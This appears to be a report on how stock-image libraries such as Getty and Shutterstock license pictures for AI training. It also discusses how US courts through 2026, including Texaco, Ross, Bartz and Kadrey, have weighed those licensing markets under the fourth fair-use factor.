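Getty, like Shutterstock, also makes commercial use of its library for AI. It told the High Court that its pictures were highly desirable for machine learning because of their quality and detailed captions. In 2023, the year it sued Stability and a year after it banned AI-generated uploads, it launched its own image generator with the chipmaker Nvidia, trained on its licensed stock pictures. Getty objects to training without permission, and in particular to training by competitors.

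Getty's later deals with AI companies fit that position. In October 2025 it licensed its library to Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Dataconomy reports that the agreement lets Perplexity display pictures with credits and links to the source but prohibits using them for AI training.

On 21 June 2026, Getty Images (2026) announced a multi-year "display agreement" under which its pictures appear in ChatGPT's search results. Dataconomy wrote at the time that Getty hadn't disclosed whether OpenAI could train on them. PPC Land's *Getty Images signs display deal with OpenAI* (2026) and Gould's *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (2026) both describe the deal as covering display but not training. Gould, assistant director of the Institute of Art and Law, adds that the exact terms aren't public. A display-only deal is more likely, because Getty would otherwise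 be helping a competitor to its own image generator.

OpenAI therefore buys training data from Shutterstock but apparently pays Getty only for the right to show its pictures.

Getty Images and Shutterstock announced a $3.7 billion merger in 2025, and the US Department of Justice cleared it in April 2026. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority would approve it only if Shutterstock's editorial business, which supplies news pictures, was sold. Getty's board voted unanimously against the sale and decided to end the merger on 6 July unless another solution was found, as Ray reported, and Shutterstock's shares fell 30% in after-hours trading. Gould confirms that the merger was abandoned that month.

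## Licensing prices and the fair-use rulings, 2024–2026

Shutterstock keeps its contracts with AI companies secret, and most public information about their prices comes from one Reuters investigation, *Inside Big Tech’s underground race to buy AI training data* (2024). Jarrod Yahes, Shutterstock's chief financial officer, told Reuters that deals with big technology firms had started at $25 million to $50 million each and that most had since expanded. MacDailyNews' *Apple in deal with Shutterstock to use hundreds of millions of images* (2024) reprints the passage.

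An unnamed person familiar with the deals identified the buyers. According to the part of the story quoted in iClarified's *Apple Signed Deal With Shutterstock for AI Training Data [Report]* (2024), Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple all struck agreements in the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Yahes, the source for the prices, wouldn't discuss individual contracts. A deal tracker, Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, adds LG, Nvidia and OpenAI as buyers at undisclosed prices.

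In 2024, Shutterstock reported its data licences together with other business in a category called "Data, Distribution, and Services", without a separate figure for AI training.

### What a picture costs

If one of these contracts covered 250 million images, about as many as the image-producing parts of DALL-E 2 trained on, a fee of $25 million would come to 10 cents an image, and $50 million to 20 cents. Reuters' source spoke of hundreds of millions of images, videos and music files, and if a contract covered 500 million works, the same fees would come to 5 to 10 cents each.

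Reuters also collected prices from other sellers, which The Decoder's *Tech giants are on a billion dollar shopping spree* summarises:

| Seller | What it offered | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Hundreds of millions of images, videos and music files | $25–50 million for each initial contract |
| Freepik, a Spanish image platform | Most of an archive of 200 million images, sold to two companies | 2–4 cents an image |
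| Photobucket, an old photo-hosting site | 13 billion photos and videos, still under negotiation | 5 cents to $1 a photo, more than $1 a video |

The highest figure is 50 times the lowest, but it comes from negotiations that had not produced a sale. Even at five cents per picture, Photobucket's whole archive would cost $650 million. Freepik's completed sales are probably a better guide, and they suggest that pictures sold in bulk cost a few cents each.

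The contract values are hard to reconcile with what contributors received. Four deals at the bottom of Yahes's range would be worth $100 million, and the contributors' 20% share would be $20 million, nearly five times Robert Kneschke's estimate of the May 2023 payout. Most of the money may have come later, since Shutterstock could have delivered the data or collected the fees over several years.

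### Is it a market price?

These figures are good evidence that a market exists but poor evidence of a market price. Only about seven of Shutterstock's buyers are publicly known, and a photographer or small library negotiating with one of them can't find out what the others paid. The sales are also in bulk, so a price of 10 cents, averaged over hundreds of millions of files, is little help in estimating what a developer would pay for the only good photograph of a rare bird.

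The licensing fee pays for permission, captions, delivery and a lower risk of being sued. Suppose a developer could scrape the same pictures for free and would pay four cents an image for the captions and convenience. If it pays ten cents, the other six are for legal safety. A ruling that training is fair use would remove those six cents, and a ruling the other way would let sellers charge more. The price therefore depends partly on what buyers expect the courts to do, which makes it awkward for a court to rely on.

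Still, a market can exist even when businesses buy in bulk under secret contracts, as they do for many goods. Legal fear also can't explain all of Shutterstock's sales, because OpenAI became a customer in 2021, more than a year before the first lawsuits over image generators. But OpenAI also kept training on scraped images, so it evidently didn't think it needed a licence for everything.

An often-cited figure in this debate is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors. The court gave final approval in July 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, calls the sum a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. The settlement works out to about $3,100 a book, at least 15,000 times the estimated 10 to 20 cents for a Shutterstock image.

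Anthropic paid the settlement to end piracy claims, not to license the books, and it had to destroy the pirated files. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies of them was not. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, so a company holding hundreds of thousands of pirated books had reason to pay far more than the books would have cost. The settlement is therefore very weak evidence of the price of a photograph scraped from a public web page.

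### The argument about lost fees

Rights holders use licence sales like these to argue market harm, the fourth fair-use factor. If Apple pays to train on a library's pictures and another developer takes them for free, the library has lost a sale. Apple also has less reason to renew its licence if the law lets every developer do this.

The circularity objection is that this argument assumes its own conclusion:

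1. The rights holder says that it lost a licence fee.
2. It was entitled to the fee only if the developer needed a licence.
3. The developer needed a licence only if the training wasn't fair use.
4. Whether the training was fair use is the question the court is trying to answer.

A book reviewer, for example, may quote a few lines of a novel without asking. If publishers began selling quotation licences, some cautious reviewers would buy them, creating a market with real prices. It would be odd if those purchases made it unlawful for other reviewers to quote for free.

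The standard reply comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 decision by a federal appeals court in New York. Scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles for their files, and the publishers said they had lost licence fees as a result. The court agreed that it couldn't count every fee a publisher could conceivably charge, so it counted only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Photocopying licences qualified, largely because publishers had set up the Copyright Clearance Center, where a company could pay for copies without writing to each publisher. The majority thought that a use was less fair when there was a ready way to pay for it, and that this reasoning would be circular only if the availability of a licence settled the whole case.

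One of the three judges dissented. He wrote that the market for photocopying licences would take shape only if courts rejected Texaco's defence, so the court was helping to create the market whose loss it then counted as harm. This is a strong objection, and the majority only partly answered it. Treating the market as one consideration among several makes the circular reasoning less damaging but does not remove it.

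Shutterstock does for stock photographs roughly what the Copyright Clearance Center did for journal articles, because a developer can pay one company for the work of about two million people. The comparison doesn't hold for images outside Shutterstock's library. At 10 to 20 cents each, the 5.85 billion images that LAION-5B links to would cost between $585 million and $1.17 billion. The largest AI companies could afford that, but no seller could license them all.

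Later decisions from the same New York court made *Texaco* less useful to rights holders. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had reproduced concert posters without a licence in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead, after failing to agree a price. The court found the use transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose, and held that the owner couldn't count lost fees for such a use as harm. The publisher's willingness to pay for pictures didn't stop it from claiming fair use. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the court said that lost licence revenue counts as harm only when the use substitutes for the original.

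These rulings make it harder to use Shutterstock's contracts as evidence against a company that scraped its training data, because a judge who finds the training transformative may give the contracts no weight.

### Four answers in 2025

The first American ruling on AI training and licence fees concerned legal research. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a rival search engine. After Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, Ross hired a contractor that based Ross's training material on the headnotes.

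In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the federal trial court in Delaware, ruled that Ross's use of Thomson Reuters' headnotes wasn't fair use. He found that Ross had meant to build a substitute for Westlaw, and added that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). It didn't matter to Bibas whether Thomson Reuters had itself used the headnotes for training. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), he held that Ross had to show there was no such market and hadn't done so.

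Sag thinks that Bibas barely engaged with the relevant case law and was plainly wrong to treat the fourth factor as the most important one, though he accepts that the finding on market harm may have been reasonable because Ross set out to compete. The finding on training data looks weaker, because Thomson Reuters had turned down the one customer known to have asked, so it is hard to say that Ross's copying cost it a fee. Thomson Reuters's best answer is that an owner may keep its material for its own products, and that doing so also has value. A seller like Shutterstock wouldn't need that argument, since it can point to contracts and payments.

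In May 2025, the US Copyright Office took a middle position in a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, which doesn't bind judges. It concluded that the fourth fair-use factor will weigh against unlicensed use where developers can get licences that meet their needs, but may favour the developer where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable, because there is then no working market to harm. On that approach, a developer would find it harder to justify using stock photographs than holiday photos by unknown photographers, even if both came from the same web crawl.

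Two judges in the same Californian federal court then rejected the lost-fee argument within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but said that copyright law didn't entitle authors to it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also brought by authors, Judge Vince Chhabria accepted the objection that the argument was circular. He said that every fair-use plaintiff could claim to have lost a fee for the disputed use, so counting such fees would always decide the fourth factor for the plaintiff.

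Chhabria's answer would also cover Shutterstock's sales, because it doesn't depend on how well developed the market is. It does depend on the use being transformative, and both judges had found that training a chatbot on books was transformative. Chhabria also suggested that a model trained on books can cause harm by flooding the market with competing books, so that people buy fewer of the originals. This theory, known as market dilution, isn't circular, because the loss comes from what the model produces and not from an unpaid licence fee. Meta won because the authors had offered no real evidence of such dilution. Alsup rejected the theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing authors.

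Stock photographers might find it easier than novelists to prove dilution. An advertiser who needs a picture of a smiling dentist probably doesn't care much who took it, and Shutterstock sells generated images on the same site as photographs.

### The Third Circuit's ruling in Ross

Ross's appeal went to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had harmed a potential market for training data, citing Ross's payment to a third party after Ross failed to get a licence. Ross replied, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, that no such market existed because nobody else had used headnotes to train AI.

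An appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the first appeal decision on whether AI training is fair use. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In her opening summary, she rejects fair use because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She doesn't mention a market for training data in that summary.

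Commentators disagree about how much that market mattered. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, attributes the fourth-factor ruling purely to competition, because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Mills reports that the court also described the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text as "rapidly developing", and said the lack of licences to outsiders didn't prove that no market existed. Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on the headnotes.

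If Mills's quotation is right, the fourth-factor holding rests on both competition and lost licence fees, and competition is the more secure ground. Mills's broader claim, that training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, is too strong. Ross competed directly with Westlaw, its advertisements compared the two, and some law firms had switched, so the court didn't need to decide whether lost licence fees alone would have been enough. Mills's article also confuses *Ross* with *Bartz* at one point, so its account calls for some caution.

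Ross's system wasn't generative either. It found passages in existing court opinions and wrote nothing new. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court emphasized this, but copyright lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately.

Some of that reasoning could help a stock library. Ross could have written its training questions from about ten million uncopyrighted court opinions, but it used the headnotes because they made the job easier. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote, in a line Brinsa quotes. A library could say the same about a developer that scraped its pictures when it could have licensed them. The developer would answer that its model makes new pictures, whereas Ross used Westlaw's own summaries to do the same job as Westlaw. Both comparisons seem fair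 for products that imitate existing ones, as Ross's did, but an image generator is a much broader tool, and a judge could easily find it more transformative.

The ruling doesn't bind the judge in Getty's American case because Getty had moved the suit from Delaware to California 13 months earlier. The case is now in the court where Alsup and Chhabria rejected the lost-fee argument, but their rulings don't bind the judge either.

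### The OpenAI briefing

The next important ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling the combined lawsuits of news publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. Stein must follow *Texaco* and the later decisions that narrowed it.

Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that outside groups had filed 56 briefs in the case by November 2026, with 29 supporting the plaintiffs, 19 supporting the defendants and eight supporting neither side. More briefs discussed the licensing market than any other issue, and at least 44 discussed market dilution, the second most common. Kang writes for Authors Alliance, which filed a brief against the dilution theory.

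The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in support of the plaintiffs that "robust licensing markets for AI training exist" and that the court should count lost sales in them as a harm. It also tries to answer the later New York decisions by arguing that training is not transformative, citing the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation. The foundation had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine, and the justices held that this served much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from. The Association of American Publishers adds that a flood of AI-generated books could reduce publishers' revenue and visibility.

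On the other side, Authors Alliance says that the fourth fair-use factor covers uses that substitute for an author's protected expression, and that new works competing for the same readers are ordinary competition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that copyright gives the novelist Julia Quinn no right to stop readers from choosing non-infringing AI-assisted romances over her *Bridgerton* books. Defenders of AI training can apply the same reasoning to licence fees and say that if training delivers no protected expression to readers, copyright doesn't protect the income from those fees, however many companies have agreed to pay them.

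The defenders have the stronger argument about circularity, at least in New York, if Stein finds the training transformative. If he doesn't, evidence of actual sales becomes important, and the plaintiffs have plenty. OpenAI itself has paid for news, in a five-year deal with News Corp that Open Data Labs lists at $250 million.

Shutterstock's contracts would fit the plaintiffs' argument well, since they are training licences and OpenAI was among the first to sign one. But the Copyright Alliance's brief doesn't list any of them among its authorities. The brief's section on training licences cites Getty's 2025 agreement with Perplexity, which prohibits AI training, according to Dataconomy.
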